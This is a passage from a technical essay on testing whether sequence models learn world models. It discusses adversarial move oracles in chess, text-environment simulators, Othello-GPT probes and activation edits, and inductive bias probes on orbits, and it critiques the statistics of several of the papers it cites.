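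|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | Next token | 96.34% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Random, 500,000 | Even spread | 95.39% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Random, 2 million | Next token | 99.14% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| Random, 2 million | Even spread | 98.62% | 93.1% | 99.9% |
| Random, 10 million | Next token | 99.86% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| Random, 10 million | Even spread | 99.85% | 87.4% | 96.7% |
| Millionbase (strong players), 500,000 | Next token | 96.40% | 82.3% | 100% |
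| Millionbase (strong players), 500,000 | Even spread | 96.71% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Stockfish (chess engine), 8 million | Next token | 99.77% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| Stockfish (chess engine), 8 million | Even spread | 99.91% | 91.3% | 98.5% |
| Lichess (human players), 16 million | Next token | 99.85% | 10.7% | 48.1% |
| Lichess (human players), 16 million | Even spread | 99.98% | 91.4% | 95.1% |

Every model made errors, even those with nearly perfect legal-move rates. The oracle forced an error in more than 41 per cent of its games against each of the twelve models trained on 8 million games or more, including those with a probe.

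A weak opponent can make a model look much safer than it is. The adversarial-detour opponent was about as effective as random play. Against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded in 51.6 per cent of games, while the random opponent succeeded in 67.3 per cent and the original illegal-move oracle in 97.2 per cent. The oracle is slower, taking about 29 seconds per game against this model, compared with 1.5 seconds for the adversarial-detour opponent.

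### Why the even-spread models seem to do worse

The Lichess model trained to spread its probability evenly has the best legal-move rate in the table, yet it failed against the random opponent more than eight times as often as the next-token model trained on the same games. Game length seems to explain much of this difference.

All the training games had at most 150 moves, and Balogh and Jelasity found that many models suddenly became very unreliable beyond that point. This especially affected the even-spread models, because they learned to treat all legal moves alike, so they play aimlessly and their games run longer. Against the random opponent, the Lichess even-spread model's games lasted 132 moves on average after the opening. The next-token model's games lasted only 50, and almost nine in ten ended without an error, presumably because it had learned to play well and quickly checkmated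 its opponent.

The breakdown of errors supports this explanation. Balogh and Jelasity count illegal moves and wrong endings separately. For the even-spread model, these add up to only 16.7 per cent of games, compared with a total failure rate of 91.4 per cent. Most of the remaining failures probably happened after move 150. For the next-token model, the two kinds of error add up to 7.3 per cent. If we count only these errors and adjust for game length, the even-spread model has a slightly lower error rate per move.

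Balogh and Jelasity take the collapse at 150 moves as a sign that the models have no abstract representation of the board, since such a representation would not depend on the length of the game. A simpler explanation is that GPT-2 learns a separate list of numbers for each position in a sequence, and training never adjusts the lists for positions beyond the longest training game. Even a network that tracked the board perfectly could fail at those positions.

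The researchers' replication with LLaMA models gives this some support. LLaMA's method of encoding token positions carries over better to longer sequences, and some of these models continued to make legal moves past move 150, though they also showed a bias towards the training length. But the LLaMA models were no sounder overall. The original oracle forced errors in 65.9 per cent of games against the LLaMA next-token model trained on Lichess, compared with about 39 per cent for the GPT-2 version.

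### Unfamiliar openings

The next-token models trained on Lichess and Stockfish games look the most robust in the table, but they were tested from openings in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that these models were steering games back towards familiar positions, so they tested the Lichess model from random legal openings that were not in its training data.

| Opening | Random opponent | Illegal-move oracle (original) |
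|---|---|---|
| Familiar, 10 moves | 10.7% | about 39% |
| Random, 20 moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| Random, 40 moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| Random, 60 moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

The error rate rises with the length of the random opening, although every opening is legal. The model therefore seemed sound partly because it started in familiar positions. An evaluator who tests a model trained on human games should report results for both familiar and random openings.

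### What a forced error proves

Unlike the compression and distinction tests, the chess test needs no acceptance threshold, because the model picks one move and that move is either legal or illegal. The result still depends on how the model picks. When Balogh and Jelasity let the models sample from their four most probable tokens instead of always taking the top one, the original oracle's success rate against the Lichess next-token model rose from about 39 to 65.4 per cent.

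One forced error disproves soundness, because a sound model must choose a valid token after every valid sequence. An opponent's failure to find an error doesn't prove the model is sound, since a better opponent might still find one, and the oracle looks only one move ahead.

The success rate also does not estimate how often the model will fail in normal use. The even-spread Lichess model makes an illegal move about once in 5,000 moves of ordinary games, but it failed in 95.1 per cent of games against an opponent looking for its errors. The first figure is the relevant one for a user who wants a model for typical games, while the second matters more if someone may try to make the model fail or if its users will face situations that the test games do not cover.

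The type of error matters as well, because a high failure rate does not necessarily mean that a model has failed to learn the rules. When the Lichess next-token model played both sides with no corrections, it failed in 42.7 per cent of games, slightly more often than against the original oracle. When the researchers corrected white's illegal moves, only 3.0 per cent of games ended in an illegal move by black, while in 21.2 per cent the model declared the game over too soon. Resignations may explain many of these premature endings, since about 70 per cent of the Lichess training games end early.

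### Text simulators over long rollouts

Researchers have found a similar gap between single steps and long sequences in language models that simulate text environments. The simulator receives an agent's action, such as opening a drawer or clicking on a product, and writes what the agent would see next. The agent, which is another language model, can then practise or plan in the simulation instead of the real environment.

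Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model to simulate several environments. They measured single-step accuracy as the share of predictions that exactly matched the real result. For longer sequences, or rollouts, they let an agent attempt a task in the simulation, then replayed its actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when it acts directly in the real environment. The ratios below are averages over seven agents.

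| Environment | Next result exactly right | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 0.67 |

WebShop has a higher single-step score than TextWorld but a much lower consistency ratio. TextWorld can describe the same situation in several ways, so many predictions that don't match word for word are still correct. In WebShop, the simulator has to generate search results without access to the shop's stock, and an agent that chooses a made-up product will fail in the real shop. When the researchers began the simulation with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to almost 1. So most of the drift for GPT-4o came from facts about the stock that the simulator could not have predicted.

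The consistency ratio can also mislead, because it compares how many tasks are completed without checking whether they are the same tasks. If an agent completes ten tasks in the real environment and its replayed actions complete ten different ones, the ratio is a perfect 1.00, even though the simulation reproduced none of the successes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, therefore use a pairwise ratio, the share of the tasks completed in the real environment that the replayed actions also complete. In this example, it would be zero.

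Huang and colleagues also explain why similar text can lead to different behaviour. An agent can still buy the right product when a simulated shopping page leaves out several irrelevant ones, but it fails when the page leaves out only the right one, even though that page looks more accurate. On a common measure of word overlap, pages missing the target product scored 0.96 and pages missing irrelevant content scored 0.80, so the harmful error got the better score.

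Their remedy is to train the simulator on how a page affects an agent's next action. A fixed language model, the reference agent, calculates the probability of the action that was actually recorded, once after the real page and once after the simulated page. The simulator gets a higher reward the closer the two probabilities are. In WebShop, this training barely changed the single-step score, which went from 79.05 to 79.19 per cent, but it raised the pairwise ratio for every agent:

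| Agent | Pairwise ratio before | Pairwise ratio after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.345 | 0.483 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.455 | 0.485 |
| GPT-4o | 0.760 | 0.840 |
| GPT-5 | 0.730 | 0.740 |

Qwen3-8B, the reference agent during training, shows the largest gain. The simulator may have become better at preserving that model's decisions in particular, so the gains of 0.01 to 0.08 for the other agents are a better guide to the general effect.

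### Missing structure or unfamiliar input

The main objection to all these tests is that they change two things at once. A detour tests whether the model has learned the nearby streets, but it also gives the model a route unlike any in its training data. The shortest-path model's training data contained no wrong turns. If the model fails after one, it may lack a correct map, or it may have a correct map but be unable to infer its position from such an unusual route.

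Several results suggest that unfamiliar input explains a large part of the failures. The taxi and Othello models that cope with detours are the ones trained on random sequences, which include inefficient routes and weak moves. Text simulators show the same effect. Li, Wang and colleagues trained one simulator on the actions of GPT-4o alone and another on the same amount of data from four different agents. For GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent absent from both training sets, the consistency ratio in SciWorld was 0.49 with the first simulator and 0.81 with the second. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such simulators, also describes drift in states outside the training data as a recurring problem.

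Unfamiliar kinds of games cannot explain every failure. Any legal chess game could have appeared among the 10 million random training games, and none of those ended by resignation. Yet the original oracle made the next-token model trained on those games play an illegal move in 44.5 per cent of games and wrongly end another 50.2 per cent. The games with the oracle lasted about 50 moves on average after the opening, well within the training length. Their positions were still new to the model, as almost all chess positions are after the opening, but a model that had learned the rules would not need to have seen them.

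Whatever the cause, a model that can get from a corner to a destination after a normal route, but not from the same corner to the same destination after a strange one, is treating equal states differently. The detour test is therefore a fair test of behaviour despite the objection, but it does not show what the network is missing.

To narrow down why the model failed after a detour, an evaluator could restart the trip, giving the model's current corner as the origin and keeping the same destination. If the model then finds a valid route, it has learned the streets ahead, and the detour must have made it lose track of its position. If it fails again, it probably has not learned those streets.

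## Looking for the state inside the network

Restarting a trip can show whether a model lost its position or never learned the streets, but it gives only indirect evidence about the network itself. An evaluator with access to its activations can look for the state by training a probe to read it from them. Editing the activations then shows whether the network uses what the probe reads.

### Training a probe

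Li and colleagues probed Othello-GPT, whose top-ranked move is almost always legal, as follows:

1. Run the trained network on many games without changing its weights, and record the 512 numbers that a chosen layer produces after each move.
2. Replay the games with an ordinary Othello program to find out whether each square is empty, black or white at that point.
3. For each square, train a classifier to predict this label from the 512 numbers.
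4. Measure its error rate on positions left out of the training.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe. If $x$ is the list of 512 numbers, the probe computes

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wx),$$

where $W$ holds one set of weights for each label, and softmax turns the three resulting totals into probabilities. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer between $x$ and the answer, so it can pick up combinations of features that a weighted sum misses.

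The linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent at every layer. The nonlinear probes did much better. For the network trained on synthetic games, their error rate fell from 11.3 per cent at the first layer to 1.7 per cent at the seventh, then rose to 4.6 per cent at the eighth and last. For the championship network, their lowest error rate at any layer was 9.4 per cent.

These rates are per square, so they have the same weakness as a next-token score. A probe that classifies 98.3 per cent of squares correctly would get all 64 right only a third of the time if its errors were independent.

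### Controls for the probe

A probe with enough training data can work out part of the board by itself. To measure how much, Li and colleagues trained the same probes on a network with random weights. The nonlinear probes were wrong about 26 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for guessing "empty" for every square. Random weights scramble the list of moves without destroying it, so some information about the board survives. An untrained network is therefore a useful control here, although it is too easy to beat in the next-token test.

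A second control tests how much a probe can memorize. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict that label. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

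| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes look equally good on the real task, but the second could have scored almost as well by memorizing. Shrinking its hidden layer reduced its ability to memorize and barely lowered its accuracy.

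*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations really encode the property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects that the best model for a random-label task is a pure memorizer, which makes the task unlike real language. Selectivity therefore measures a probe's capacity to memorize and doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

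In a board game, the obvious shortcut for a probe is the move number, since the board fills up steadily. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models by shuffling the real labels among activations from the same position in a sequence. For Othello, an evaluator could shuffle the boards among games at the same move. A probe that relied only on the move number would do equally well on the shuffled boards.

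The test positions also have to be new to the probe. Li and colleagues split their data by position, so the training set could include a board and the test set could include the board one move later, which has most of the same discs. Splitting by game avoids this. A stricter split would also exclude any test board that appears in a training game, because different games can reach the same position.

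### What a probe has to show

Even a well-controlled probe may read information that the network never uses. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a layer whose activations have two parts. The state can be read from the first part, but all later layers depend only on the second. A probe would find the state, even though erasing it would not change the network's output.

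Their definition starts with a simple function, usually a linear one, that maps a network's activations to a simplified state of the world. They add several conditions to exclude trivial cases:

- The world model is learned if no equally simple function could read the state from the input.
- It is emergent if no equally simple function could read the state from the output.
- It is causal if some aspect of the output depends on it in a predictable way, and causally complete if it determines the whole output.
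- It is local if all this holds only for some kinds of input.

In Othello, the first condition separates finding the empty squares from finding the colours of the discs. A linear function of the input can find the empty squares, because the occupied ones are just the four central squares and those already played. Probing for empty squares therefore reveals little about what the network has learned. Probing for colours is a better test, because working them out requires keeping track of flipped discs.

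The definition depends on what is inside the network, so perfect predictions are not enough to meet it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a lookup table could predict every board in noughts and crosses, yet few people would say that it has a model of the game. Vafa and colleagues judge a model by the continuations it accepts. A network can meet one definition but not the other, so anyone who claims that a network "has a world model" should say which definition they are using.

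### Editing Othello-GPT's board

To test the causal condition, researchers edit the state inside the network and check whether its output changes to match. Li and colleagues chose one square in a game in progress and adjusted the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe read a different colour there. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the changed board.

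When Li and colleagues edited a single layer, the next layer often restored the original colour, because it also drew on activations from earlier moves, which the edit had not changed. They therefore repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen point onward. A network may use the state even if editing only one layer has no effect.

The tests used 1,000 boards that legal play can produce and 1,000 that it can't. If a changed board had $N$ legal moves, an error was either an illegal move among the network's top $N$ predictions or a legal move missing from them. The original predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the possible boards and 2.59 on the impossible ones. After the edits, the averages were 0.12 and 0.06. Every illegal move in the top $N$ pushes out a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means the network got every move right in at least 94 per cent of the tests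 on possible boards.

The result for impossible boards is the strongest evidence here. No game in the training data could have led to them, so the network can't have memorized the moves for those boards. It must compute the moves from something the edit changed.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes' failure depended on how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). They tested their probes on 1,000 games held out from training.

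| Method | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 37.0% |
| Most common state of each square at that move | 61.8% |
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. A linear probe can't combine ownership and turn in this way because it computes only a weighted sum. The nonlinear probe had been converting "mine" and "yours" into colours. If a linear probe fails, an evaluator should therefore try other descriptions of the state before concluding that the network doesn't represent it.

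The best baseline in the table uses only the move number. The untrained network's 37 per cent is worse than always guessing "empty", which suggests that the probe fitted it poorly.

The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per test, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Adding the "empty" direction, which erases a disc, left 0.02. These edits worked as well as the earlier ones but needed no step-by-step search, so the directions the probe found seem to be the ones the network uses.

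### One board or many local rules?

The edits show that Othello-GPT uses an internal representation of the board, but not how it computes that representation. A person would update the board after every move. A transformer with eight layers can't do this for 60 moves, because each update depends on the result of the one before and eight layers allow too few sequential steps, so it has to compute the board with a shortcut.

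In 2024, interpretability researchers proposed that the shortcut is a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules that each cover a small part of the board. Singh and colleagues describe one of them. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't depend on the colours of the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. It also doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The 2024 analysis found 610 other neurons that respond almost exactly when the board contains a line of discs that makes a certain move legal.

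Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, at most four yes-or-no questions deep, to predict the neuron's activity from the board. In the layer they highlight, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When they took neurons that the trees predicted well in several layers and replaced their activity with the trees' predictions, the network still chose legal moves. When they removed these neurons instead, performance dropped sharply.

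They also tested how specific the rules were. For each square, they chose two lines of discs that could make a move there legal, then switched off the neurons whose trees matched the first line. Outside the central 4-by-4 area, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions with the first line and 0.76 per cent with the second. The neurons therefore respond mainly to their own line. But even in positions with the first line, the probability usually stayed above that threshold, so other parts of the network must also support the move.

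At first sight, these findings conflict with the idea of a single internal board. But Singh and colleagues also found evidence for one. After training a probe that read the board with 99.4 per cent accuracy, they erased the directions it used for each square and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was 33 per cent, which they describe as no better than chance. If the network kept a second copy of the board in a linear form at that layer, the new probe should have found it. (The exact figure is odd, since guessing "empty" would score higher, so the new probe may have been poorly fitted.)

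The two views are compatible if many local rules write to one shared board and many others read from it to find legal moves. But the board doesn't explain every prediction. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which their probe read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer at which all the top predictions were legal. From about move 30 onward, the predictions were sometimes legal at an earlier layer than the board was correct, and this became more common as the game went on. Simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Yet edits to the board late in the game still worked, leaving 0.112 errors per test, so the network seems to use both methods. By the definition above, its board is causal but not causally complete.

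How the network computes the board matters to an evaluator as much as whether it represents the board at all. A program that applied the rules of Othello would handle every square and line the same way, but a collection of local rules can have gaps in unusual positions, and neither high probe accuracy nor successful edits would reveal them.

### Comparing networks and detecting illegal moves

Yuan and Søgaard worried that a probe might succeed through accidental correlations, so they compared networks with each other instead. They took the final activations of two language models for the same Othello positions and fitted a linear map from one set to the other. Across seven pairs of models, the average cosine similarity after mapping ranged from 69 to 97 per cent. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes provided.

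It seems weaker to me than that reading allows, since the compared models had trained on only 20,000 games.

On synthetic games, models trained on that little data made illegal moves 27 to 38 per cent of the time, so their activations can be similar without containing a correct board. The similarity could come from simpler features that all the models represent, such as the last move or the number of moves played. Without an untrained baseline or any edits, the comparison can't distinguish a unified board from a shared set of local rules.

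In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for the rules of the game rather than the state of the board. They took positions from 800 legal games and replaced the move played with an illegal one, either onto an occupied square, onto an empty square where it trapped no discs, or onto a square legal only for the opponent. They then used linear probes to classify the move from the activations after it. The examples in each set shared a history and differed only in the last move, and the researchers split the data by game.

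The probe that distinguished legal from illegal moves was right 89 per cent of the time. Given one move of each kind, it rated the illegal one as more likely to be illegal 94 per cent of the time. A second probe, which also classified the type of violation, was right 78 per cent of the time. Surprisingly, it did worst on violations involving occupied squares, which take the least knowledge of the board to detect. This suggests that the activations do not clearly record which rule a move has broken.

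Cao and colleagues also tried a detector that needs no labelled illegal moves. It measures how much the activations change from one turn to the next, since illegal moves tend to produce unusually small changes. It ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The figure rose to about 75 per cent when they first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set.

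These results fit either view of Othello-GPT, because either a shared board or a set of local rules could make illegal moves look different. Because the researchers inserted these moves, the results also do not show that the network registers its own mistakes before making them. When Cao and colleagues let the network play by sampling from its probabilities, it made an illegal move in 115 of 1,000 games. They left causal tests to future work.

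### Why the chess evidence points the other way

Balogh and Jelasity put linear probes on the last layer of their chess models and concluded that the models' predictions depend little on the board state that the probes read. Part of their evidence comes from training a probe together with the network, which rewards the network for making the board state readable. The table compares ordinary next-token training with and without this joint probe. Piece accuracy counts only squares that hold a piece or where the probe predicts one, because a probe can otherwise score well by predicting that squares are empty.

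| Training games | Joint probe | Piece accuracy | Legal moves | Games lost to an error: random opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10 million | No | 88.1% | 99.86% | 67.3% |
| Random, 10 million | Yes | 100.0% | 99.85% | 69.9% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | No | 88.6% | 99.77% | 14.9% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | Yes | 100.0% | 99.75% | 17.6% |
| Lichess, 16 million | No | 91.8% | 99.85% | 10.7% |
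| Lichess, 16 million | Yes | 100.0% | 99.83% | 7.5% |

The joint probe made the board almost perfectly readable but barely changed how often the models broke the rules. The main exception is the Lichess model in unfamiliar positions. After 60 random opening moves, the joint probe reduced its failure rate against a random opponent from 49.5 to 34.3 per cent.

Balogh and Jelasity also used gradients to find which change to the activations would most increase the probe's error and which would most increase the next-token prediction error. If the probe and the next-token prediction relied on the same features, the two directions should be similar. They were almost at right angles in every model, with average cosine distances between 0.966 and 1, where 1 is exactly a right angle.

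This is weaker evidence than it looks, because activations in these models have 768 dimensions, and in a space that large even two random directions are nearly at right angles. The last layer is also a poor place to look, since the network may have used the board in earlier layers and no longer need it. In Othello-GPT, the board was harder to read from the last layer than from the one before it.

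Their third piece of evidence comes from the opponent that steers the game towards positions where the probe misreads the board. Among models trained on 8 million games or more, only 2 to 19 per cent of the illegal moves it provoked were legal on the probed board. (The paper's main text describes these figures the other way round, but only this reading fits its argument.) So having the wrong board, at least as the probe read it, usually wasn't why the models made illegal moves. But the figures lack a baseline, which matters because most illegal moves would still be illegal on a board with one or two misplaced pieces.

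This opponent also won less often than random play against many models, which Balogh and Jelasity take as another sign of a weak causal link. Game length complicates the comparison. Against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, this opponent forced an error in 54.1 per cent of games, compared with 67.3 per cent for random play. But its games averaged 44 moves, while the random opponent's averaged 107, so it was about twice as effective per move. This could mean that misreading the board does lead to errors, or that both become more likely in strange positions.

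Karvonen (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. Editing chess models' internal representation of the board changed their moves to fit the edited position, much as in Othello.

The choice of games can't fully explain the disagreement, because Balogh and Jelasity took their Lichess and Stockfish games from Karvonen's datasets. The format may matter, since Karvonen's models read standard chess notation one character at a time, while Balogh and Jelasity's read starting and ending squares. Karvonen's probes also labeled pieces relative to the player about to move, while Balogh and Jelasity's labeled them as black or white, which had hidden the linear representation of the board in Othello-GPT. But Balogh and Jelasity's probes were still about as accurate as Karvonen's, so the labels are probably not the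 main cause.

The type of test seems more important. Karvonen changed activations inside the network and observed the effect on its moves. Balogh and Jelasity compared gradients at the last layer and studied errors that an opponent had provoked, but did not edit the network's internal board. A network could use its internal board in most positions and still break the rules when other heuristics outweigh it. Both sets of results would then be correct.

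Editing the activations of Balogh and Jelasity's models at a middle layer, with labels relative to the player, would test whether the models use the board state that the probes find. If the edits work in ordinary positions but fail where the models make illegal moves, the models represent the board but don't always use it. If the edits fail everywhere, even when repeated across layers, the probes are probably reading information that has little effect on the models' moves.

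## Fine-tuning the model on new questions about the state

Probing and editing test a network without training it further. But people often want to put a trained model to a new use, such as predicting the force on a planet after training it on orbits. A model that has learned the state should need only a few examples to learn a new quantity that depends on it. Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into a test called the inductive bias probe in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. The test fine-tunes the whole network (continues its training on new data) and examines only the resulting predictions. Despite its name, it does not read the network's activations.

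### How the test works

Many rules fit any small dataset. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some of those rules when predicting unseen cases. Vafa and colleagues start from David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over all possible rules, no learner does better than any other on unseen cases, so a learner can only do well on the kinds of rule it favours. A model that has learned Othello's board should favour rules that depend on the board over rules that depend on something else, such as the order of the moves.

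For a domain with a finite number of states, the procedure is:

1. Give every state a label of 0 or 1 at random.
2. Sample 100 sequences, and label each one with the label of the state it leads to.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model to predict these labels.
4. Record the copy's predictions on a fixed set of other sequences.
5. Return to the original model and repeat with new random labels, until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
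6. Compare pairs of the other sequences, and count how often a copy gives both the same label.

Accuracy would be the wrong measure here, because a state that does not appear among the 100 examples could have either label. The test measures consistency instead. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that sequence $x$ leads to, and $m_D(x)$ the prediction of the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$. The two scores, before rescaling, are

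$$\text{respecting state} = P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{distinguishing state} = P\big(m_D(x) \neq m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

They resemble compression and distinction, but they describe what a model learns next instead of which continuations it already accepts.

Four sequences from the line walk can show how the scores behave. Two end at position 2 and two at position 3. Each cell lists one model's predictions after four rounds of fine-tuning with different random labels.

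| Sequence | Position | Tracks the position | Uses only the last move | Ignores the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| right, stay | 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| right, right | 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| right, right, stay | 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| **Respecting state** | | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Distinguishing state** | | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

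Even the model that tracks the position distinguishes the states only half the time, because two states often get the same random label. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. (One passage in the paper reverses the scale, but that cannot be right.) The natural way to do this is to double both scores and then subtract 1 from the respecting score. The model that uses only the last move then scores 0 on distinguishing and 0.5 on respecting.

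A model that answers by tossing a coin for each sequence would score 0 for respecting state but a perfect 1 for distinguishing it. So a high score for distinguishing state can come from noise, and it means little unless the model also scores high for respecting state.

### Continuous states and the oracle

Planets have positions and velocities that vary continuously, so almost no two sequences share a state exactly. The general version of the test replaces "same state" with "similar state". It measures how well a copy's prediction on one input can be worked out from its prediction on another:

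$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\min_{h} \; \mathbb{E}_D\big[\ell\big(h(m_D(x_i)),\, m_D(x_j)\big)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is a measure of error and $h$ is any function from an allowed set. In the orbit experiment, $h$ leaves the prediction unchanged and $\ell$ is the squared error, so $\hat I$ is just minus the average squared difference between the two predictions.

The evaluator builds an oracle, a simple learner given the true state, to determine how similar the predictions should be. The oracle fits the same small datasets with the best function of the state from a set the evaluator considers reasonable, such as linear functions. The evaluator then groups pairs of inputs by how closely the oracle's predictions agree and plots the model's average agreement for each group. If the model generalized from the state as the oracle does, the points would lie on the diagonal.

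### The orbit experiment

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences, each from a different solar system with one to ten planets. They cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and used the bins as tokens, which gave 20 billion tokens in total. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. Its predictions of planets' positions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

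Under Newton's laws, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine where the planets go next, so these make up the state. The researchers created 100 datasets, each with 100 examples whose outputs were linear functions of this state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

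A more concrete test used the force between a planet and its star, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points. It predicted the force poorly at the remaining points. An oracle that averaged the forces at the two training points with the most similar true states did well, so the examples contained enough information.

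They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of the force across 10,000 solar systems. To its predictions they applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five random samples of systems, which they call galaxies. The search found a different formula for each sample, and none was Newton's law. When applied to the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law all five times.

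The search for a force law succeeded with the oracle, so the different formulas it returned for the transformer are good evidence that the transformer's predictions follow no simple law of force. They are weaker evidence for Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs different laws for different samples. All five samples came from the same test set and the same fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. One formula was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is the planet's mass. This is practically constant, because the simulated planets had at most a thousandth of the sun's mass. The search returned nested sines for another sample, so it probably failed to find any pattern.

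The failure also persisted when the researchers trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses and gave it two labelled points from every orbit it had to complete. The fitted formula was $m_1 e^{-r}$, which correctly decreases with distance but is still wrong.

### Five architectures on the line walk and Othello

The researchers ran the finite version of the test on the five-position line walk and on Othello, using a transformer and four other types of network. Those four are RNNs, LSTMs and the newer Mamba and Mamba-2, which read one token at a time and keep a fixed-size memory. In each cell below, the first number is for a network fine-tuned from random weights, and the second is for one pretrained to predict the next token.

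| Network | Line walk: respecting | Line walk: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
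| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

On the line walk, next-token training clearly helped, but less than one might expect in such a small domain. With 100 examples and only five positions, each position should appear in the sample many times. Yet if we undo the rescaling, the pre-trained transformer gave the same label to two sequences ending at the same position only about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. All the networks did better on shorter lines, and the transformer was consistently the weakest.

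The Othello results are harder to interpret. Next-token training lowered every network's distinguishing score, and the trained transformer was no better at respecting the state than an untrained one. Taken at face value, this means that training on 20 million games made the transformer worse at learning about the board.

Another experiment in the same paper contradicts that reading. Vafa and colleagues trained the networks on three new questions about the board: which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and a similar question about the edges. Next-token training improved the accuracy of all five networks on all three questions. The transformer's accuracy on the first question rose from 75.4 to 95.6 per cent.

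The paper reports that models with better scores on the inductive bias probe also do better on these questions. It combines the two scores into a ratio, respecting state divided by one minus distinguishing state, and gives correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. But it omits their signs, which are negative when the correlations are recalculated from the published scores, so a higher ratio went with lower accuracy. Much of the negative correlation comes from the untrained RNN, whose near-random predictions give it a ratio of about 23, while the other nine networks have ratios between 1.4 and 4.5. Without it, the correlations are still negative, at about −0.55, −0.49 and −0.43. The respecting score alone fits the paper's claim better, with positive correlations of about 0.53, 0.59 and 0.77 across all ten networks.

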